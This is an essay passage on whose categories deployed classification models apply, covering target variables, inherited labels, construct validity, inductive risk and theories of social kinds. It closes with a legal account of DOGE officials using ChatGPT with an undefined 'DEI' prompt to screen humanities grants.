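# Whose categories does a deployed AI model use? Value-laden classification in consequential decisions

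## What it means for a model to apply someone's categories

A classification model assigns cases to categories, such as an email to "spam", a scan to "tumour" or a tax return to "suspicious". Public bodies and companies use these models to help decide whom to investigate, admit or treat, and what to fund. Some of the categories are value-laden, meaning that nobody can draw their boundary without a judgment about what is good, normal, harmful or important. Examples are "good employee", "family" and "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Before the US government ended more than 1,400 humanities grants in 2025, a staff member used ChatGPT to identify the ones related to DEI. According to the Miami Herald, he testified that he had not defined the term and did not know what definition ChatGPT had applied.

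It is hard to say whose judgment went into that sorting. At least three parties had some connection with it: the developer, which builds or trains a model; the deployer, which uses it to make or inform decisions; and the decision subject, the person whose case it is.

### Three uses of the word "ontology"

A system's set of categories is usually called its ontology. Brown (2025) points out in *Ethics and AI Classification* that in philosophy the word usually means the study of being, which covers work as different as Plato's theory of forms and Heidegger's history of the question of being. Database engineers use it to mean a written list of terms and the relations between them. WordNet, a database of English words that Princeton University developed in the 1980s and that anyone can inspect, is an ontology in this second sense. It groups synonyms into concepts and links the concepts by an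 "is a" relation; for example, a coffee table is a table.

In the wider, practical sense that matters for decisions about people, a model's ontology is the set of things, categories and relations that the system can recognise and act on. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) uses a similar definition that also includes what the system treats as evidence. Much of this ontology may not appear in any document. If a housing form has a box for children but none for grandparents, the system cannot take grandparents into account, even if staff know about them. If a language model reads the applications, its ontology also includes whatever meaning of "household" it learned in training, which nobody has written down.

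### A grant for crowded homes

Two correct counts can lead to different decisions if they use different definitions of "household". For example, a hypothetical city pays a grant to households with more than two people per bedroom. Two grandparents, two parents and two children share a home with two bedrooms. If "household" means parents and their children, the count is four people, or exactly two per bedroom, and the family does not qualify. If it means everyone who eats together, the count is six, or three per bedroom, and the family qualifies.

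If the city wants a model to sort the applications, the definition of "household" can enter at seven points, and different people usually control them.

The earliest is the choice of target variable, the outcome the model predicts. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an essay on American discrimination law, sets out the problem, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) restates it for the Council of Europe. "Class labels" divide the target variable's possible values into mutually exclusive categories. People roughly agree on the labels for spam, but not for "good employee". A company might choose "rarely late". If poorer people live further from work and immigrants are on average poorer, that choice will count against immigrants who outperform their colleagues at everything else. The city could similarly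 choose to predict "crowded home" or a different outcome, "application that an officer would have approved".

The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) call defining the target "the data miner's task", but in the company studied in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), what the model should predict was a matter of negotiation. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team there and followed a project on car loans. People inside the company negotiated the target, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. Sometimes the choice depends on what the data can predict. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. One set out to predict the "health complications" of diabetes, began with heart conditions, found them hard to predict,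 and switched to kidney function. The meaning of "complications" changed because one kind was easier to predict, although the project was a demonstration of a method and the researcher said a clinical model would have called for more care.

### Inherited labels

The list of permitted labels comes next. Developers often adopt an existing list, so the person who chose the labels may have done so decades earlier and for another purpose.

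The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, first presented in 2009, that drove much of the progress in image recognition. Its creators took their vocabulary from WordNet and removed the concepts that WordNet itself marked as offensive, but 2,832 categories of person remained, among them "Bad Person" and "Spinster". Crawford and Paglen, in *Excavating AI*, found a child in sunglasses filed under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* traces such terms to WordNet and "the archaic values that it encoded". ImageNet inherited the category of failure with the rest of the vocabulary, and it seems unlikely that anyone on the project ever decided that a picture can show whether someone is a failure.

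The ImageNet team later reviewed the list in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). They asked twelve graduate students to flag categories that were offensive, or that might offend when misapplied, and the students flagged 1,593. The team judged only 158 of the remaining 1,239 to be visual, since a photograph cannot show, for instance, whether someone is a philanthropist. They recommended using only those 158 for training, dropping about 94% of the original categories of person. Philosophers as well as engineers disagree about whether a better list would solve the problem or whether sorting people is never neutral.

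### From labelled examples to a decision

Someone then has to label the examples. For ImageNet, online pieceworkers did this. According to Yang and colleagues, each worker saw one concept, its WordNet definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Workers had no way to reject the concept itself. In public administration the labels often come from old files, so past officials have labelled the examples without knowing it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program from its earlier admissions decisions, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and applicants with an immigrant background. If the city's officers have always counted parents and children, a model trained on their files will learn to do the same, even if the regulation contains no such rule.

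Input features are the facts the model receives about each case. The developer does most of the choosing, but only from what the deployer already holds. The city has no record of who eats with whom, but it may have the names on the tenancy agreement and could use the number of names as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that can't be measured directly. Proxies can also replace the target. The standard example, discussed at length in *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), is American software for choosing patients who would benefit from extra care. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs but used care costs as the target instead. Costs reflect access to care as well as illness, and Black patients had cost far less than white patients with comparable needs. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

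A score leads to no action until someone sets a threshold. The deployer more often does this; in hospitals, Guerdan and colleagues note, data scientists may work out the threshold with clinicians. A small change in the threshold can change who qualifies. If the city had written "two or more people per bedroom" instead of "more than two", the family would qualify on either count, and the dispute over grandparents would not affect its case.

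With a language model, the wording of the prompt is another way for someone's categories to enter a decision. "Is this household overcrowded?" and "Count everyone who sleeps at this address and divide by the number of bedrooms" may select different households, and the person who writes the prompt may be a caseworker or contractor whom nobody asked to make policy. Mushkani counts both prompts and thresholds as governance decisions, which seems right, though few offices would classify a prompt that way.

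The other is the default meaning, which a language model gives a word when nobody has defined it. The developer shapes this meaning by choosing the training text and making later adjustments, but in a sense nobody decides it, because quite possibly no one at the company ever considered the word "household". A deployer who leaves the term undefined adopts the default meaning.

### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

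Testing a model measures how often it agrees with the labels it is tested against, and those labels depend on the rule the labelers followed. Suppose the city sets aside 200 old applications. One group of clerks labels them by the parents-and-children rule, and a model trained on that rule matches every label, scoring 100%. A second group labels the same applications by the shared-meals rule, and a second model, trained on that rule, also scores 100%. If the two rules give different answers for 16 of the homes, each model will score 92% against the other group's labels. The 8% shortfall comes entirely from the difference between the rules, since each model applied its own rule correctly in every case.

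Passi and Barocas describe a related problem with using police arrest records to stand in for crime. The same skewed process labels both the training data and the test data, so the test measures how well the model predicts the label rather than the true outcome. Whether someone committed a crime is still a fact independent of the records, but there is no further fact beyond the labels about who belongs to a "household". The reasons for preferring one rule have to come from the purpose of the grant, not from the data. If the purpose is to relieve crowding at night, the grandparents take up as much room as anyone, and who eats with whom doesn't matter. If the city expects each couple to apply for a home of its own, counting only parents and children makes some sense.

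Social scientists have a vocabulary for part of this, and Jacobs and Wallach brought it to computing. A construct is the abstract thing one wants to measure, such as crowding or need. An operationalisation is the particular way of measuring it. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurements capture the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- face validity: the results look plausible
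- content validity: the measure covers the whole of the construct and nothing foreign to it
- convergent validity: it agrees with other measures already known to be sound
- discriminant validity: it does not pick up some other construct by accident
- predictive validity: it predicts related facts that did not go into it
- hypothesis validity: it supports what researchers have good reason to expect about the construct
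- consequential validity: the effects of using it are ones people can accept

The care-cost models fail several of these even if they predict costs perfectly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that grade the output of other models.

It does not settle how to define "household", though, as Jacobs and Wallach make clear. People who share an understanding of a construct may still disagree about how to measure it, which is a disagreement about measurement. If they understand the construct itself differently, they disagree about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want them to argue about those values openly, because mathematics hides the disagreement from the people the system will affect. Consequential validity does bring in values, since assessing it means asking what sort of world the measurements help to make, but people have to answer that question.

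In practice, however, Guerdan and colleagues found their interviewees flexible about validity and strict about predictive performance. One interviewee decided whether a project should go ahead using a fixed cut-off of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The sample was small, with fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but the explanation they suggest is persuasive. Performance, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single number. Whether a project goes ahead therefore tends to depend on predictive performance, which cannot show which definition to use.

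### Two kinds of complaint

A person can object to a decision that went against them in two ways. They can challenge how the category was applied, by saying "I do not belong in this category". Suppose another family, two parents and three children, lives in two bedrooms, but their file lists only two of the children. They can say that the city has its facts wrong, because they have 2.5 people per bedroom and qualify under the city's own rule. A person can also challenge the category itself, by arguing that it is wrongly drawn or should not decide the matter. The family of six has this kind of complaint. The city has its facts right, but the family says that grandparents are part of a household and the rule leaves them out.

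The two problems need different remedies. With a birth certificate, a junior official can correct the first in the file that afternoon. The second requires a change to the rule, which alters the result for every three-generation home in the city and probably the budget too. An appeals officer may have no power to make that change. If the model learned the rule from its training labels, even a sympathetic officer may not know where to find it.

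The line is not always sharp, either. One of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed worked with vets to define diabetes in dogs. Over 20 or 30 rounds, they looked for dogs that the current rule had misclassified and rewrote the rule each time. Enough complaints about single cases can add up to a new category. But that happened here because the data scientist listened to the vets, and the vets had the authority to say the rule was wrong. This is called standing, a recognised power to have one's objection heard and acted on, rather than just to be consulted.

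### Ontological flattening

Mushkani builds an account of what can go wrong around standing, and calls the failure ontological flattening. A diagnosis requires four conditions together:

1. The original concept is contested, depends on context or belongs to a particular history.
2. The system fixes it into a restricted category, proxy, metric or rule for combining judgments.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, turns into "noise", or becomes unavailable to those who interpret the results.
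4. The people affected lack meaningful standing to contest or revise the choice, before or after use.

The housing model could meet all four conditions and still score 100%. The meaning of "household" is contested, and the labels define it as parents and children. The developer might also discard the files on which clerks disagreed, and appeals might be limited to errors of fact.

This is why Mushkani separates flattening from bias and measurement error. Researchers who report bias or misclassification usually accept the available labels and judge the outputs wrong or uneven relative to them. Measurement error is an instrument's failure to capture its stated target. Flattening is a fault in the authority of the labels or the target, so it can occur even when the measurement is flawless. A bad proxy may be one cause of flattening.

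The evidence is less developed than the definitions. Mushkani draws on expert interviews and three of Mushkani's own earlier projects about images of city streets and public spaces, using them as illustrations rather than proof. In one project, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The project then used majority votes to turn judgments on those criteria into preferences between images for training. People preferred the new model's images to the old one's more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral. Mushkani suggests that a neutral answer may record a real trade-off or disagreement that a forced choice would discard. This is plausible but hard to check, because a neutral answer can equally mean that the two images were much alike.

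Mushkani accepts simplification, which every computer system needs, when the system's scope is limited, its makers document their reasons and keep a record of known alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can appeal or seek revision. The city could meet all these conditions and keep its rule. It might use the parents-and-children count for this one grant, publish the reason, record the six-person count beside it, and give a panel the power to change the definition. If the panel heard the family out and kept the rule, the family would still not get the grant, even though the decision would not count as flattening under these conditions.

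So the test is largely procedural, and a harsh category with a good appeals process can pass it. Mushkani sees some of this danger and allows an ontology to be excluded if it denies other people equal standing or erases their legally protected rights, provided that someone gives public reasons and the exclusion can itself be appealed. A definition that stays within those limits may still be a poor one, even if it was adopted fairly.

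## Whether people can be classified neutrally, and who has the authority to do it

Calling a definition of "household" poor assumes that a better one exists. If that definition is better because it matches how the world is really divided, experts could in principle find it without relying on anyone's values. Several philosophers deny this, and their arguments differ enough that one can fail while another holds.

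### Many real groupings

In *Disorder*, the philosopher of biology John Dupré (2025) argues that no single classification is objectively best. He holds that things share many real properties, but no set of these is an essence that fixes which kind a thing belongs to. Which shared properties are worth grouping by depends on what the grouping is for, so anyone who picks a classification also picks a purpose.

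Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that things can be grouped in many overlapping ways, all of which reflect properties the things really have. A carpenter, for example, treats cedar as one kind of wood because it resists rot. Botanists place the trees that supply it in at least three genera, including the junipers, but the carpenter's grouping is not a mistake. Biologists also disagree among themselves, and use more than two dozen definitions of a species.

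The same holds for groupings of people. Geneticists have used a program called *structure* to sort people by genetic similarity, and the researcher must specify how many groups to find. When set to five, it produced groups that roughly match the continents. When set to six, it also separated out the Kalash, a people of about 4,000 in northwest Pakistan. Dupré accepts that the genetic markers are a fairly reliable guide to the continent a person's ancestors came from, so the groups have a real basis, even though the researcher chose how many there would be.

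Inflation shows how such a choice can cost people money. Statisticians measure it with a basket of goods, and no single basket matches what everyone buys. If luxuries get cheaper while food and housing get more expensive, poorer people face higher inflation than the average, and a pension tied to the average leaves them worse off.

Realists reply that some groupings explain far more than others. A chemist can predict much more about how a sample will melt and react from knowing that it is lead than from knowing that it is grey. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, adds that people who say "lily" are not trying to pick out a natural kind, so the mismatch between their word and botany is not evidence that natural kinds don't exist. He also thinks biologists might still integrate their rival definitions of a species. In reply, Dupré (1996) concedes that the definitions might converge, but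 thinks the evidence against this is stronger than Wilson allows. Other philosophers now define natural kinds partly by how well they support human inferences. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, argues that this approach is defensible but no longer fits traditional realism.

The realist reply is hard to reject for chemical elements. It is much weaker for "household" or "good employee", because nobody expects to discover a hidden structure that all households share. Categories also serve many purposes besides explanation. Even if one definition of "household" best explained how flu spreads, a housing office would have no duty to use it when awarding grants.

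### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call concepts such as "courage" and "kindness" thick because they both describe and evaluate, whereas thin concepts such as "good" only evaluate. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova extends this idea to scientific claims. She defines a "mixed claim" as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment.

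"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim that depends on a value judgment even if every measurement is correct. Some psychologists measure well-being as a balance of positive over negative emotion, some as satisfaction with one's life and some as good functioning. Choosing one of these definitions means taking a view of what is good for people, and that view limits what a study can find. For example, researchers who use only a life satisfaction questionnaire cannot identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well.

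Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) gives the classic reply. Nagel distinguished appraising, which endorses an ideal, from estimating, which only judges how far something has the features of that ideal. Alexandrova restates his proposal as a method for writing conditional sentences, such as "If well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it." A reader can accept that sentence without agreeing that well-being is life satisfaction.

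Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose what follows the "if", and that such choices keep coming up, even in the details of a protocol. She also thinks that strictly dividing the labour, so that scientists handle facts and others handle values, would waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they know how orphans fare in institutions.

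Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends Nagel by arguing that defining the terms may come before science rather than form part of it. A researcher might choose a definition only because nobody has studied it yet, or because most of the community holds it. Peters also argues that philosophers or legislators who settled the values without asking what scientists know would be doing their job badly.

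Peters seems to have the stronger argument about published research, since a finding loses very little by being conditional. A deployed model is in a different position. The city's software can report that a home is not crowded if "household" means parents and children, but the city cannot refuse the grant conditionally. Whoever refuses it on the basis of that report has adopted the definition for that decision.

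### How sure is sure enough

People who agree completely on a category may still be unsure who belongs in it. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter here too:

1. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore decides that the evidence is strong enough.
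3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
5. So scientists make value judgments as scientists.

Rudner's examples were a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Nobody would demand the same certainty about both.

Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Heather Douglas revived the idea in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and found the problem at an earlier stage of research, when scientists label their evidence. Pathologists who read the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling the borderline slides malignant risks overstating the danger, and calling them benign risks understating it, so the consequences of error already matter when choosing a label.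 Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that building a model that sorts cases into two classes is itself an attempt to minimise the inductive risk of its intended uses.

Choosing a probability of recovery below which to withdraw treatment from a patient in a coma means weighing two harms. Let p be the patient's probability of recovering, L the harm of withdrawing treatment from someone who would have recovered, and V the harm of continuing treatment in vain. Withdrawing has an expected harm of p × L and continuing has an expected harm of (1 − p) × V, so continuing is better when p is greater than V / (L + V). *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) reports that clinicians in practice often use a threshold of 1%. On this simple model, that implies that losing a patient who would have recovered is 99 times as bad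 as treatment in vain. A threshold of 10% implies that it is nine times as bad, and data about recovery can't show which ratio is right.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can state a probability and leave the decision to others. He argued that they could not set one correct threshold for accepting a hypothesis anyway, since the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and held that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Gregor Betz argues in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid this problem by hedging. They can give a range, or say only that something is possible, until the claim is as safe as the everyday certainties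 that people rely on without weighing the consequences of error.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends a version of its conclusion on pragmatic grounds for scientists who advise governments.

Hedging works badly once a system has to act. An estimate of "between 2% and 60%" may be a respectable finding, but a ventilator has to be either on or off. Jeffrey denied only that the scientist must choose the threshold, not that somebody must. If a model shows a probability to a doctor, the doctor can choose. If software refuses a claim or flags a person by itself, the threshold is in the software, and the developer or deployer has made the value judgment. The deployer could have the software pass uncertain cases to a person, but someone would still have to decide how uncertain a case must be to get passed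 on, and delay has drawbacks of its own.

Jeffrey's reply also assumes that the modeller can reach the probability without such judgments. The cardiac arrest study by Schoeffer and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that.

### Ten ways to fill in a missing outcome

When doctors see no chance that a patient will wake after a cardiac arrest, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody can learn whether he or she would have recovered. A developer training a model on past patients has to decide how to handle those cases.

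Schoeffer and colleagues had records of 2,676 patients from one American medical centre. They knew the true outcome for 1,026. For the other 1,650, or 61.7%, the outcome was unknowable because treatment had been withdrawn. They also had expert ratings of these lost outcomes, which developers rarely have. An international panel of 38 specialists had reviewed patients who died after withdrawal and rated their chances had treatment continued, on a seven-point scale from no chance to more likely than not. Three different experts had rated each of 1,428 cases.

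The researchers trained ten models that differed in how they handled the missing outcomes. The table gives the share of withdrawn patients whom each model put at or below the 1% threshold.

| Treatment of the missing outcomes | Withdrawn patients at or below 1% |
|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to known patients who resemble them | 31.0% |
| Assume every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
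| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 23.4% |
| Use all three expert ratings separately | 6.7% |
| Use the average rating | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic rating | 0.6% |
| Use ratings only where the experts agree | 10.9% |
| Use ratings only where all three put the chance at 1% or less | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weight for known patients who resemble the withdrawn | 42.7% |

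The models scored almost the same on patients with known outcomes, between 0.921 and 0.927 out of a possible 1.0. Yet for 323 of the withdrawn patients, about one in five, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. Which model was more pessimistic also varied by patient. The model trained on the most optimistic ratings gave one patient a chance above 70%, while the model that copied similar patients gave the same patient less than 5%. For another patient, the reverse was true.

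Every method needs an assumption that nobody can check or that is known to be false. Leaving out the withdrawn patients gives an unbiased model only if they are missing at random, which they are not. It is odd to assume that every withdrawal was correct if the model is meant to improve on doctors' decisions.

This problem differs from the one with "household". In the study, recovery meant following spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. The difficulty came from a missing fact about what would have happened, not from a dispute over that definition. So the results don't make recovery a value-laden category, but they show that a label can remain unsettled even with all the available facts and excellent test scores. They also count against Jeffrey. The argument for using the most optimistic rating is that doctors give up too soon. That is a view about which error to guard against, and it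 changes the probability before anyone has set a threshold.

The study is better evidence that the spread exists than of how large it is, because the patients came from a single centre and the researchers converted each rating to the top of its band. For example, "small chance", meaning 5% to 10%, became 10%. This probably made the predictions of the models trained on expert ratings more optimistic than midpoints would have. The researchers suggest predicting something with a knowable answer instead, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past.

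### People who respond to their labels

A label can be self-fulfilling even for patients in a coma, who cannot react to what doctors write about them. If a doctor judges a patient hopeless and the patient dies after life support is withdrawn, a model trained on the file learns that such patients die.

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), Ian Hacking argued that people who learn how experts classify them may come to see themselves and behave differently. The experts' description then no longer fits, so they revise it, and the process starts again. His best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the United States from the 1970s, patients began to show more personalities than earlier patients had, and clinicians changed their account of the condition to match. Hacking concluded that kinds of people, unlike quarks, keep changing and are partly made by those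 who study them.

Rachel Cooper argued in *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004) that such feedback does not rule out human kinds being natural kinds. Bacteria also change in response to the drugs that doctors choose by classifying them, and they remain a legitimate object of science. Feedback alone also does not prove that a classification carries values. That conclusion requires classifiers to be responsible for the changes they cause, which is plausible when they can foresee those changes.

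A housing office could foresee some of the ways people will adapt to its categories. If the city counts the names on a tenancy agreement, families will learn to add the grandparents, and the number of names will come to measure how well people know the rules. Keeping the category secret would prevent this, but then people could not object to it.

Dupré makes a similar but bolder claim about race. He argues that "racism causes race", because social barriers to intermarriage have kept groups genetically distinguishable when they would otherwise have mixed. He uses "racism" broadly, for any preference for marrying within the group. The argument is better at explaining why differences of ancestry persist than how they arose, which was largely because populations lived far apart.

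### Experts, legislatures and the people classified

If a system that acts cannot avoid value judgments, somebody needs the authority to make them. Experts have a claim to that authority because they know what tends to follow from a definition, as psychologists who study orphans do. But Alexandrova describes two ways experts go wrong. The first is "imposition", when they build in a view that the people they study have good reason to reject. Some eminent economists, for instance, proposed to measure national well-being only by the average ratio of positive to negative emotions, though citizens might think that justice or mutual trust matters too. The second is "inattention", when experts don't notice that they have made a value judgment. For example, a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

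The people classified know their own lives and bear the consequences of the label. They also disagree with one another and have their own interests. A wider definition of "household" helps the family of six, but if the city's budget is fixed, it takes a grant away from another family that is also being classified.

Legislatures can weigh one family against the other, and voters can remove the legislators. A statute can also settle a question without proof that the answer is correct, which is useful when no correct answer is available. However, a majority can exclude a minority from a category. Legislators also face the difficulty Alexandrova raised against Nagel, because choices about values keep coming up after the law has passed. For example, someone still has to decide whether a student who comes home at weekends belongs to the household.

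On balance, the legislature has the strongest claim to settle a public category, but only where it has made a decision. If a statute leaves "household" undefined and a language model supplies its default meaning, no legislator chose that meaning.

Alexandrova proposes three rules: unearth the value presuppositions, check whether they are invariant to disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she adds that legitimacy depends on making the judgments openly and including the people concerned, not on getting well-being "right". Checking for disagreement would take little effort and would help the city. Its two definitions gave different answers for only 16 of the 200 old applications. The other 184 families would get the same decision under either definition, so the consultation could concentrate on homes like the 16.

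### Missing concepts and imposed kinds

Consultation helps only if people can put their objection into words that others understand. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes the case of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, so she gave personal reasons, and the office turned her down. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when prejudice in society has left a gap in shared concepts, so people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience or cannot make others understand it.

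Critics such as Rebecca Mason and Gaile Pohlhaus have objected that marginalised people often understand their situation well and have words for it, but more powerful people ignore them. The grandparents' family, for example, already has the concept of a three-generation household, but the city's form has no box for it, and inventing a new word would not add one. Fricker's account also leaves open which proposed concepts an institution should adopt, since people on every side of a dispute can say that the official vocabulary omits their experience.

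In *Ontic Injustice* (2020), Katharine Jenkins argues that society can wrong people simply by making them members of a social kind, if membership brings constraints they should not be under. Until 1991, English law generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. On Jenkins's account, making a woman a wife under that law wronged her even if her husband never harmed her.

Jenkins's account identifies a wrong that occurs before anyone uses the power, so she can answer the objection that talk of social kinds adds nothing to saying that the law of marriage was unjust. By the same reasoning, a label that lets inspectors enter someone's home without notice might wrong that person even if no inspector comes. But the account needs a prior theory of what people are owed, because someone who thinks the inspections are justified will see no injustice in the label.

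Sally Haslanger goes further and proposes redesigning concepts. In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), she asks what purpose a concept should serve and defines it to serve that purpose. Because her purpose is to fight injustice, she defines women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because of bodily features it takes as evidence of a female role in reproduction.

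Jenkins pointed out in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that Haslanger's definition excludes trans women whom others do not see as female. Alex Byrne argued in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that the ordinary word "woman" already has a biological meaning. The definition also implies that a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, which Haslanger accepted. Others object that redefining a word changes the subject. For public decisions, the most serious problem is that a government with a different idea of justice could use the same method to reach the opposite definition.

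Haslanger states her aims in revising social concepts. Wang (2026) argues in a conference talk that AI models revise them too, but without anyone stating an aim. Developers face unavoidable trade-offs, so a model's concept differs from the human one and can replace it once in use. Wang thinks this can change who people are, because they understand themselves partly through such concepts. A concept can shift during development, as when the data scientist switched from heart disease to kidney disease because it was easier to predict. Whether the people who use a model then adopt the revised concept is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a good deal between offices.

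### Which influences are legitimate

Many philosophers of science now ask which values should enter research rather than whether values enter it at all. Holman and Wilholt (2022) named this "the new demarcation problem". Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, applies the problem to machine learning and finds that two answers dominate there.

One approach to values in classification is to approve or forbid particular ones, for instance by requiring fairness and excluding prejudice, but people in a plural society disagree about which values count and how to rank them. The other approach, common among engineers, is to allow any value that does not reduce performance. This cannot decide between the city's two models of "household", because each scored 100% on its own labels.

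Streppel lists further strategies that researchers have explored less in machine learning. Some philosophers look at the role a value plays. Douglas, for example, would let values help decide how much evidence is enough, but not substitute for evidence. This works well for thresholds but helps less with definitions, because a city choosing between two meanings of "household" isn't missing evidence that a value could replace. Others ask whether a choice meets standards that people rely on, or whether the whole institution meets certain conditions, such as being open to criticism.

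Streppel proposes a test called contextual adequacy for judging between strategies. An acceptable strategy must produce systems fit for a specific purpose in a specific setting, so a model must represent its target accurately and also suit its users, its method and the background circumstances. An accurate medical system may fail in a hospital where doctors trust it too much. Requiring equal outcomes across demographic groups may be sensible in one setting but bad in diagnosis, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

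This rules out judging a model by its performance alone. It also requires developers to state a purpose, which many would find harder than they expect. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (Nyrup, 2022) warns that transparency has limits as a way of handling values. A purpose can be stated openly and still be bad. Streppel allows that people may reject some purposes outright, but they can't identify those purposes by checking whether a model fits them. If the city's purpose is to spend as little as possible, counting only parents and children may serve it very well.

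## How ChatGPT was used to decide which humanities grants were "DEI"

In April 2025, the US government ended humanities grants whose purpose Congress had set out in law. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency founded in 1965 that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Its statute allows support for projects that show the "diversity and richness" of the country's heritage, and expressly mentions minority, inner-city, rural and tribal communities. The agency's chair must also give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

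More than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, ended within three days, most of them because someone had connected them with DEI. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026) reconstructs the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Congress had never told the agency to avoid DEI, and the people who set out to remove it do not seem to have agreed on what it was.

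A proposal normally passes through panels of outside experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chair decides whether to fund it. The agency very rarely ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants, and in the cases he recalled the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

### The orders, the ratings and the keywords

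President Trump started the process with two executive orders on 20 January 2025. In Order 14151, he told agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" grants "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and to identify organisations that had received such funding since January 2021. In Order 14168, he defined "gender ideology" and told agencies to stop funding it, but McMahon quotes no definition of DEI from Order 14151. On 26 February, in Order 14222, Trump gave agency heads thirty days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body he had created inside the Executive Office of the President.

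NEH staff first reviewed the grants the agency had awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI, environmental justice and gender ideology as low, medium, high or "not applicable". Michael McDonald, the acting chair, testified that the purpose was to identify grants the agency might end. The ratings did not end any grants by themselves. They were crude, but unlike the later lists, they distinguished slight connections with DEI from strong ones.

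Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, run a grant programme or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms on a list headed "Detection Codes", which included "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous, People of Color), "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "solidarity" and "melting pot". He did not search for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an account of the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

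A keyword search can match a grant's subject without detecting the grant's view of it. "Melting pot", for instance, usually refers to immigrants assimilating, which many opponents of DEI favour, but the search would catch a book praising assimilation as easily as one opposing it. Fox put the grants he disliked under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were "subjective". The "craziest" included a virtual reality project about Indigenous knowledge at Mesa Verde National Park and a book about HIV/AIDS activism in prisons. McMahon found nothing to suggest that either official had read the agency's statute.

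The day after the meeting, Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they read the column of short project descriptions and checked the size of each grant and whether any money was still unpaid. They did not open the applications. When asked whether the descriptions were exhaustive, he called them "thorough".

### A yes-or-no question about an undefined term

Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT their descriptions with a standard prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT then had to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding "a brief explanation". Fox testified that he left DEI undefined and did nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of it would not discriminate by race.

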